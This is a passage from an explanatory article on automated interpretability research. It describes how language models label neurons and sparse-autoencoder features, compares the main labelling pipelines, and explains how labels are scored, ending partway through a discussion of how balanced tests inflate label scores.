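# Interpretability research by language-model agents, and how its results are checked

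## What is being automated, and why

Automated interpretability uses software, since 2023 mostly language models, to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so a finished model is a very large set of numbers with no record of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its early work as largely manual, with researchers examining neurons one at a time and reporting what they saw. Language models now do a growing share of this work, from labeling single neurons to running whole studies.

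### The parts and the tools

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that two kinds of component update. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to the hidden state, so the state at any layer is roughly the token's starting representation plus everything that components have added so far. This makes analysis much easier, because researchers can examine what each component contributed. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a particular token. The subject model is the model whose internals are being studied.

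A network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept, and some neurons come close. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves, each neuron at its own orientation. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers could find no subtle property that the three share. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons harder to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic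 neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

If concepts share neurons, a better unit may be a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for such directions. It takes a hidden state $h$ and rewrites it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed bias, $d_f$ is the direction of feature number $f$, and $z_f \ge 0$ is that feature's activation on the current token. Standard training minimises

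$$\Big\| h - b - \sum_f z_f d_f \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activation, which pushes most of the $z_f$ to zero. The resulting dictionary has many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dictionary of 131,072 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. One of the target concepts is Portuguese. A good Portuguese feature activates strongly on Portuguese sentences and stays inactive on English sentences about Portuguese.

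An SAE identifies its features only by number. Somebody has to write each label, a short description of what the feature responds to, and the label can be wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that was first automatically labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests showed that it responds mainly to informal French. The label for another feature remained unresolved because "code and equations" and "technical scientific prose" fitted it about equally well. SAEs reduce polysemanticity but do not eliminate it, and enthusiasm for them has cooled. According to a 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams extracted different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely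 awe-inspiring, or to text with no visible connection to God.

A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task. In the standard example, the task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a published circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit has 18 attention heads, sorted by function into six groups.

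Activation patching tests whether a component matters to such a task. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and then on a counterfactual one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the correct next word is "John". The researcher then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the model becomes more likely to produce "John", that head carries information about which name to produce. If nothing changes, the head probably does not matter here, though another component may have compensated for the change.

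Steering pushes along a direction. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_f ,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and reads what comes out. With the Portuguese feature, replies to English prompts should drift into Portuguese. Since a push in almost any direction changes something, Tan and colleagues compare the steered reply with an untouched one and with one steered along a random direction of equal size.

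Interpretability research includes patching and steering because observing activations alone does not show what they cause. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its work on automatic labels, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. A label that mentions only full stops does not distinguish between these two functions.

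### Three degrees of automation

Researchers have automated very different amounts of interpretability research, and much confusion about what "automated" systems can do comes from treating these cases as the same.

In a fixed pipeline, people decide on every experiment and a language model performs one step. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label for the neuron. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the same method, applied to SAEs for text or images, as the most common approach. Haklay and colleagues built a fixed pipeline for circuits. It applies the same tools to ten task prompts, draws the counterfactuals for patching at random, and gives all the output to Anthropic's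 Claude Opus 4.1 to read once. A reviewer of such a system knows in advance exactly what evidence the model had. The drawback is that no one gathers more evidence after the model responds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando regard one-shot labels as useful for exploration but brittle once someone looks for counterexamples.

An interpretability agent with a set task chooses its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues give their agent one component of a known circuit. The agent writes three to five hypotheses, requests experiments to tell them apart, reads the results and repeats the process until it settles on an answer, which takes an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent tests each candidate label for a feature on 12 new texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revises the label where it failed. Choosing its own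 experiments does not guarantee that an agent gives better answers. On six published circuit analyses, Haklay and colleagues' agent and their fixed pipeline agreed with the human explanations about equally well.

The most autonomous systems also choose what to study. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a topic from a user and forms its own hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. Separate agents then run the experiments, check the results and decide whether to revise. In a case study of models that confuse a fact with what somebody believes about it, the system proposed that two internal computations interfere with each other, and searched for the attention heads responsible. People still set the scientific objective and the criteria for success.

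The borders between these levels of automation are not sharp. For example, a user can ask InterpAgent for "features related to Spanish" without knowing which ones to inspect. InterpAgent searches for candidates before explaining any of them, so it makes part of the choice that a person would otherwise make. A reviewer has more to check as more of the work is automated. A fixed pipeline can misread its evidence. An agent can also collect the wrong evidence, and an agent that forms its own hypotheses can carefully investigate a question that was not worth asking.

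### From 2022 to 2026

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which describes single neurons in vision models in free-form language. They believed it was the first system to do this for individual features. Bills and colleagues applied the idea to language models in May 2023. Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, also lists Neuron2Graph, by Foote and colleagues, under 2023. Also in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues scaled them to Claude 3 Sonnet.

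The use of agents began with MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues published in 2024 for interpreting vision models. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht call its iteration perhaps the main advance over the OpenAI pipeline. For LatentQA, also published in 2024, Pan and colleagues instead trained a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues followed in 2025 with Activation Oracles, and Huang and colleagues with Predictive Concept Decoders. That year Bricken and colleagues also published work on auditing agents, and in October *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduced SAIA, a successor to MAIA. The 2026 agents described above date from March (Haklay and colleagues), May (InterpAgent) and August (Mechanist). Tan and colleagues' benchmark, which compares ten agents on the same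 search task, followed in September.

### The argument for automation

OpenAI made most of the case in 2023, and later work largely repeats it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Networks have too many parts for people to study.
2. Each analysis takes skilled people a long time.
3. Model labour is cheap, and it improves with each new model.
4. So coverage, the share of a network that anyone has examined, can grow with computing power and need not wait for more trained researchers.

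The arithmetic behind the first two steps is hard to dispute. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI labelled has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes each, one person would need 51,200 hours, or about 25 working years, to go through them once, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Careful work takes far longer than ten minutes per neuron. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. For curve detectors alone, they gathered seven lines of evidence. For one of these, they set a curve detector's weights by hand and checked whether it behaved like the original. Haklay and colleagues say that each circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time.

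Whether the size of the network matters depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete causal account, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at whatever helps with a particular task. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses a certain request may need to understand only a few of its features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue that the difficulty is then knowing where to look. Automation may help with that too, but not because the network has so many neurons.

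The third step is the most open to doubt. OpenAI called its procedure "quite compute intensive", so it is cheap only compared with paying for an expert's time. There is decent evidence that better models do better work. OpenAI's label scores rose with the capability of the explainer model (the one that writes the labels), and Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between agents' results on their benchmark and a general index of model ability. But the subject models, the ones being explained, are also growing. In the 2023 experiments, as Atkinson and Feucht summarise them, scores improved slowly as the explainer got larger and fell sharply as the subject model got larger. Coverage of the newest models grows only if explainers improve faster than their subjects become harder to explain. Those measurements concern raw neurons and models now three years old, so they need to be repeated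 before they can support a forecast.

Even if all four steps hold, they support only a conclusion about quantity. Getting from many labels to much understanding requires two more premises, which summaries of the argument tend to omit: the outputs are accurate enough for how they are used, and people can find the errors with less effort than redoing the work would take.

Accuracy was low at first. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8 on its measure of how well a label predicts activations. It found most of those neurons uninteresting. Newer systems do better, but how accurate the labels need to be depends on their use. A researcher searching a dictionary for candidate features to test by hand can tolerate many bad labels, but a developer who wants to claim that a model has no feature for deception can't, because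 a single wrong label may hide one.

A little algebra ties the two premises together. Let $H$ be the cost of one analysis by a person, $M$ the cost of the same analysis by a model and $C$ the cost of checking it, and suppose that a fraction $e$ fails the check and goes back to a person. Automation saves money when

$$M + C + eH < H, \quad\text{that is,}\quad M + C < (1-e)\,H .$$

If half the outputs fail, the model's work and the check together must cost less than half as much as an expert's analysis. Cheaper models reduce $M$, but this soon stops helping, and the result then depends on $C$ and $e$. The formula also overstates the benefit of automation because it assumes that the check catches every error.

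Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share of the explanations, such as 5 per cent, which would be about 6,550 labels even for Tan and colleagues' single-layer dictionary. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it does not identify the wrong ones among the other 95 per cent. The mistakes are also not independent, because one explainer model can repeat the same error across every feature it describes. Reviewers also have no definitive answers to compare the explanations with. Haklay and colleagues note that the outputs are open-ended and can vary substantially from run to run, and that two equally valid explanations may differ in framing or level of detail, so a mismatch with an expert's account does not by itself show which of the two is wrong.

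## Writing a label for a neuron or feature

Most published labels come from the same procedure. Researchers run the subject model over a large sample of text and record when each neuron or feature activates. For each one, they choose some of the activating excerpts, mark the tokens responsible, and give the excerpts to an explainer model, which writes a short description. The explainer usually has no other information about the feature, so the label depends heavily on which excerpts the researchers choose.

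### One feature, step by step

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version of the procedure, built by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. One of its examples is feature 209, from a dictionary of about 131,000 SAE features for layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B.

They first ran Gemma over 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token stretches, and saved the features' activations on every token. A feature that never activates in the sample can't get a label this way. On average, 15 per cent of the features in a layer never activated, and 30 per cent activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1 per cent never activated.

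Next they chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the feature was active, and put double angle brackets around the activating tokens. After each excerpt they listed those tokens with their strengths. A practice example in the prompt has brackets around "over the moon", with strengths of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". They instructed the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common, without mentioning the brackets.

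The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, wrote two labels for feature 209 from two different selections of excerpts. The first label, based only on the strongest activations, described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. The second, based on excerpts across the whole range of strengths, was wider and added zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The wider label predicted the feature's behaviour better. A model judging whether the brackets were in the right places was correct 95 per cent of the time with the wider label and 80 per cent with the narrow one, while guessing would give about 50. (The next section explains this kind of test.) The feature probably responds partly to spelling, since "buffer" and "Buffy" share letters but not a meaning. The narrow label leaves this out.

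### Three pipelines

Later work followed the approach of OpenAI's 2023 pipeline. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" as a typical label. About a thousand labels scored highly, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

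The labels scored poorly partly because the neurons themselves were hard to describe. Atkinson and Feucht describe a follow-up experiment in which OpenAI searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain, adjusting each direction to fit its label and then rewriting the label. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The 0.72 is inflated because the search optimised the same score it reported, but a gap that large suggests that GPT-4 could write good labels for things that were easier to describe. EleutherAI's pipeline labels SAE features for this reason.

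Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, returned to labeling neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They focused on the explainer, generating many candidate labels and training it on the best ones.

| | OpenAI | Paulo and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | SAE features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
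| Text sample | 50,000 excerpts | 10 million tokens of web text | A million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text |
| Examples shown | The 20 strongest | 40, normally from across the range | 10 to 20 of the strongest |
| Marking | Every token paired with a number from 0 to 10 | Brackets, with strengths listed afterwards | Brackets only |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task |
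| Candidates per label | 1 | 1 | 25 |

Neurons in Llama can take negative as well as positive values, so Choi and colleagues wrote separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron's most negative activations fall on mentions of the American west coast and its most positive on mentions of the east coast, so a label based only on the positive activations would miss the west coast.

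The layout of the prompt also matters. OpenAI's format puts the activation strength after every token, and Choi and colleagues at Transluce got better labels by replacing these numbers with brackets. Paulo and colleagues found that listing the strengths after the excerpt, where they don't interrupt the text, helps very slightly. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores at Transluce and did not help Paulo and colleagues.

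### Strongest examples or a spread

OpenAI found that the strongest examples gave better labels than random ones, and Transluce also used the strongest examples. This makes sense for neurons, whose weaker activations are often noisy. For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues compared the strongest examples with excerpts sampled evenly across ten bands of activation strength, using more than 500 features. The median score for judging marked tokens was 0.73 with the strongest examples and 0.77 with the evenly sampled ones.

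That gain is small, and the test was biased towards it because the scoring examples also came evenly from all ten bands. Labels written from the strongest examples made it easier to rule out text on which the feature is inactive, but harder to recognise weak activations. They scored slightly higher on a measure that takes less compute and compares the label with each text by numerical similarity.

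Using a spread of examples can also make a label much worse. Feature 293, in layer 32 of the same model, responds to food, often leftovers, as its strongest examples clearly show. The explainer saw only common function words in a random selection, and wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.57, close to guessing, while the one about food scored 0.89. Feature 209 showed the opposite pattern, so neither way of choosing examples is reliable for an individual feature. A sensible default is to write a label from each selection and compare their scores on the whole range of activations.

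The activation range that matters depends on how the label will be used. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they were investigating depended on activations well below the top, which their labels might not describe. Someone asking why a model gave a particular answer is usually looking at a moderate activation, and a label based on the few texts with the most extreme activations in billions of tokens may not apply to it.

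### A larger explainer, or more attempts

Beyond a certain size, larger explainer models seem to write only slightly better labels. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the median label score was 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for the 70B version, and 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. The researchers had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. The scores may also level off because of the test. If a feature has no precise description, or the scoring model applies good labels badly, all competent explainers will score about the same. These models all date from 2024, so the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

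Generating several candidate labels helps more reliably, because a single attempt varies so much. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for one neuron in the last layer of Llama. Two describe technical terms or official documentation and score below 0.05. Another describes mentions of stability and reliability and scores 0.08. The best label, which scores 0.86, lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ". The neuron responds to a pair of letters across alphabets, and the explainer had mistaken this spelling pattern for a topic in the three low-scoring labels. With only one attempt, any of the five could have become the published label.

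To make this affordable for a whole model, Transluce proceeded in stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, at both ends.
2. A smaller model, trained to predict activations from a label, scored the candidates.
3. The team trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning label directly from the excerpts.
4. The trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama, and the team kept the best.

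An untrained GPT-4o-mini needs about 150 candidates to match what the trained version achieves with 50. Choi and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on labels for 8,000 neurons, and it did slightly better than the trained GPT-4o-mini. A specialised explainer can therefore be small, but training it requires a good scoring model to imitate.

On 100 neurons, their automatic labels averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The scoring model had been trained on labels from a similar explainer, which could have favoured the automatic labels, but they also scored higher with an untrained scorer, 0.38 to 0.34. However, the expert took 3.6 minutes over each neuron and wrote roughly three candidate labels, while the explainer had 25. The result shows that many automatic attempts plus selection can beat a few quick human ones, but not that the explainer understands neurons better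 than a person who studies one for a day.

Selecting the highest-scoring labels also favors labels that exploit quirks in the scorer. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer can learn links between wording and activation that make no sense to a human reader. They checked for a simpler kind of overfitting by scoring 100 of the chosen labels on fresh excerpts, and the scores fell by only 0.04.

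### One label or several

If a neuron has several unrelated meanings, a single label must either omit some or be vague enough to cover them all. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only for accurate, sparse reconstruction are also "routinely polysemantic", because that objective doesn't require each feature to represent only one concept.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron a label for each meaning it seems to have. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from the strongest excerpts, and a second prompt splits them into single conditions. An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The system takes one condition from each group and rewrites it up to five times to raise its score. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending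 on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than most.

There is little evidence that several labels work better than one. The only scored baseline is NeuronScope without its rewriting step, and that version also produces several labels, so the comparison tests only the rewriting. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama, which supports revising labels, the subject of a later section.

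The printed examples are also less convincing than the averages. For one neuron, a label in the Transluce style lists small American cities such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. These describe one idea at three levels of generality rather than three separate meanings, and if the broadest label is true, the other two are redundant.

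In another example, neuron 8893 in layer 5, the method goes wrong partway through. One of GPT-4o's three drafts is entirely about words like "Calculate" and "Compute". Splitting the drafts produced 16 conditions, two of them about calculation, and clustering reduced these to six. None of the six final labels mentions calculation, while three concern hash signs or comments in code. One also describes oddly placed double curly brackets. Elsewhere in the paper, the pipeline puts these brackets around activating tokens, so GPT-4o had probably described the marks rather than the text. EleutherAI's instruction never to mention the marks guards against this error. Rewriting could not correct the mistake because it only polishes the conditions that survive clustering.

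Grouping the activating texts by cause avoids some of these problems. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLens, a method that identifies the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation. It groups texts that share many contributors and has the explainer label each group separately before combining the results. In Gemma-2-2B, the method found about 1 group per feature in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. Groups based on shared causes more plausibly represent separate meanings than groups based on similar wording, but the number of groups still depends on the clustering settings.

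### Labels from what a feature does

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature and leave out its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition and, when active, promotes words related to war. Together, the two facts suggest that the feature handles phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact suggests alone.

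They propose two ways to find the effect. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction $d_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_f).$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. With VocabProj, the explainer writes its label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. TokenChange instead runs the model on 32 short random prompts, with and without the feature held at a high value, and uses the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs no text, but unlike TokenChange, it ignores what later layers might do with the feature.

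Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, shows the tokens each feature promotes next to its ordinary label. For a feature labelled as references to the film "The Avengers", the most promoted tokens include "Avengers", "Ultron" and "superheroes", so the feature's input and output agree. These lists are noisy, though, and this one also includes "Creed" and "helic".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels by steering a model along a feature and asking an LLM judge to pick the resulting texts from three sets, using only the label. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. For features of Gemma-2 2B's hidden state, the judge picked the right set 49 per cent of the time with labels from activating text, 57 per cent with VocabProj labels and 55 per cent with TokenChange labels. Labels from activating text did better when the task was to predict which inputs activate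 a unit. On neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for VocabProj labels. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tasks.

The researchers also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41 per cent of the pairs similar. In 23 per cent the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23 per cent the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. A reader who sees only the input label will therefore often miss something about the feature's role, even when the label has passed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had raised the same problem for OpenAI's labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise it as finding that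 the labelled neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate features that never activate in the text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and constructed inputs using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the features from the hidden state, but only 9 per cent of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful inputs consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token.

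Some features are easier to describe by their output than by their input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation but has no simple description of its input. Features with poor input labels tended slightly to have better output labels, which suggests that some features seem hard to label only because the label describes their input rather than their output. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) extends this approach to images by steering an image encoder while it processes a blank white picture, so that the attached language model describes whatever the feature adds.

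Output labels don't work well for every feature. A feature that tracks position in a sentence may not promote any particular word. VocabProj also works poorly in early layers, because their output goes through much more processing before the model predicts a word.

### Labels from the weights

WeightLens, also by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, does without an explainer model. It works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer does to its input instead of rewriting a single set of activations. In a transcoder, the direct influence of an earlier feature $j$ on a later feature $i$ is

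$$z_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i),$$

where $z_j$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_j$ is the direction it writes to the hidden state, and $e_i$ is the direction that activates the later feature. The text determines $z_j$, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights.

WeightLens compares $e_i$ with the starting representation of every token in the vocabulary and keeps only extreme matches. It also looks for earlier features with unusually strong connections to feature $i$ and adds their tokens to the list. It then runs each candidate token through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms, are the label. The method can also add the tokens that the feature promotes.

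After the final check, only 25.4 per cent of features in Llama-3.2-1B had a label, compared with 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 58.8 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The rest mostly depend on context, which fixed connections between tokens and features cannot capture. WeightLens labels generally match or beat labels written from activating text at identifying inputs that activate the feature. They do worse on purity, which means that the features also activate on text the labels do not cover. Features that pass the check are also easier to label with the ordinary method than those that fail, so WeightLens is mainly an efficient way to label the easier features without an explainer inventing patterns.

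### Labels too vague to use

OpenAI's team noticed overly broad labels in 2023, and the problem persists. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that explainers often produce descriptions like "variety of words on variety of topics". Labels that are less obviously too broad can score well. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one Gemma feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. With that label, a model judged marked tokens correctly 90 per cent of the time, because the marked words were linking verbs such as "is". When asked which whole passages activate the feature, the model was right only 43 per cent of the time, because the label leaves out the context that distinguishes these uses of "is" from others.

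An accurate label can fail to identify its feature because the same label fits many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this "descriptive collision". Testing each label against random text will not reveal the problem, since random text rarely activates the feature's near neighbours. Anyone who picks a feature from a dictionary by its label should compare its activations with those of similarly labelled features before steering or drawing conclusions.

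Wording also varies with the explainer. For one GPT-2 Small feature, Neuronpedia shows a label by GPT-3.5 Turbo about Marvel characters and films, and another by GPT-4o-mini about details of upcoming film releases. A search for "Marvel" would match only the first label. Occasionally the explainer's working notes appear in place of a label, as in another Neuronpedia entry, which contains notes on book and film titles.

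One remedy is to restrict the language used in labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer write structured patterns instead of free sentences. These patterns were as accurate as ordinary labels, and they were shorter and more consistent. Their fixed structure also let the researchers measure how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer. The structure makes labels easier to compare, but the explainer still has to find the right pattern in the excerpts. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, described in a later section, addresses that weakness.

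## Scoring a label

Nearly all the label scores in the previous section come from one kind of test. The researcher gives a second model the label but not the feature's activations, and asks it to predict where the feature is active. The closer its predictions are to the recorded activations, the higher the score. The tests differ in what the second model must predict and in the text they use, and the choice of text can affect the score as much as the label does.

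### Predicting activations token by token

OpenAI's 2023 pipeline used simulation scoring. A simulator, in this case GPT-4, reads the label and an excerpt and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations $s_t$ and real ones $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

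A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator whose predictions are all half the true size still scores 1.

Most neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation. OpenAI therefore reported scores on a mix of five excerpts with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. This "top-and-random" sampling raises the scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) repeated their scoring with random excerpts only and got significantly lower scores, though their SAE features still scored better than the alternatives they tested.

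OpenAI also proposed a more demanding version, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,n{=}s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,n{=}\mu),\;m(x)\big)\big]} .$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron, $s(x)$ its simulated activations and $\mu$ its average activation. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if this does no better than replacing them with the average. The score takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

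Ablation scoring gives more weight to prediction errors that change the output, but it does not test whether the label describes the neuron's effect. In the earlier example, a neuron activates on full stops and causes the next word to start with a capital letter. A simulator given a label that mentions only full stops could predict every activation and score 1.

### Telling active text from inactive text

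OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi are the two dominant scoring systems, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Paulo and colleagues released Delphi with their labelling pipeline. They argued that an SAE feature is zero on almost all text, so a label should above all separate text where the feature is active from text where it is not. Four of the five scores they proposed test this separation. The fifth, intervention scoring, concerns the feature's effects and comes up at the end of this section.

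In detection, a judge model reads the label and a set of excerpts and picks out those that activate the feature. It does not have to find the activating token, so a label that identifies the right topic but the wrong token can score well.

Fuzzing adds marks around some tokens in each excerpt, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Fuzzing has the opposite weakness, since a label that identifies the tokens but leaves out the context can score well, especially for common words. The label about linking verbs in the previous section is an example. Running both tests on the same label helps find either fault.

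Surprisal scoring uses a language model's own predictions of the text. For an excerpt $x$ and a label $z$, it computes

$$v(x)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed dummy label. A good label should make active excerpts more predictable and leave inactive ones about as surprising as before. Embedding scoring turns the label and the excerpts into vectors and measures how similar they are, much as a search engine matches a query to documents. It is the quickest of the four, but it gives little credit for anything that a general measure of similarity does not capture, such as spelling or position.

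Surprisal and embedding give each excerpt a number instead of a yes or no. To turn these numbers into one score, Paulo and colleagues use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active excerpt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(v^+>v^-)+\tfrac12 P(v^+=v^-).$$

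Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers also use it for detection and fuzzing, taking the judge's confidence as the number.

To see which scores match human opinion, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The rating scale ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation, with no option for text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. These correlations are the usual argument for trusting the tests that need less compute, but they are weak evidence that a score can detect a label that is too broad.

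### Why a balanced test flatters a label

Most current tests use about as many active excerpts as inactive ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a common method in which GPT-4o-mini classifies 20 excerpts per neuron, 10 active and 10 inactive. Ordinary text has a much smaller share of active excerpts, and this difference can completely change what a score means.

Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of 100,000 snippets of ordinary text. A judge using the label flags 90 per cent of the active snippets and 5 per cent of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, where half the snippets are active, the judge is right 92.5 per cent of the time, because it classifies 90 per cent of the active snippets and 95 per cent of the inactive ones correctly. On the full 100,000 snippets, it flags 900 active ones and 4,950 inactive ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged snippets are active.

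In general, let $\pi$ be the share of snippets that are active, $r$ the share of active snippets the judge flags (its recall) and $f$ the share of inactive snippets it flags by mistake. The share of flagged snippets that are really active, called precision, is

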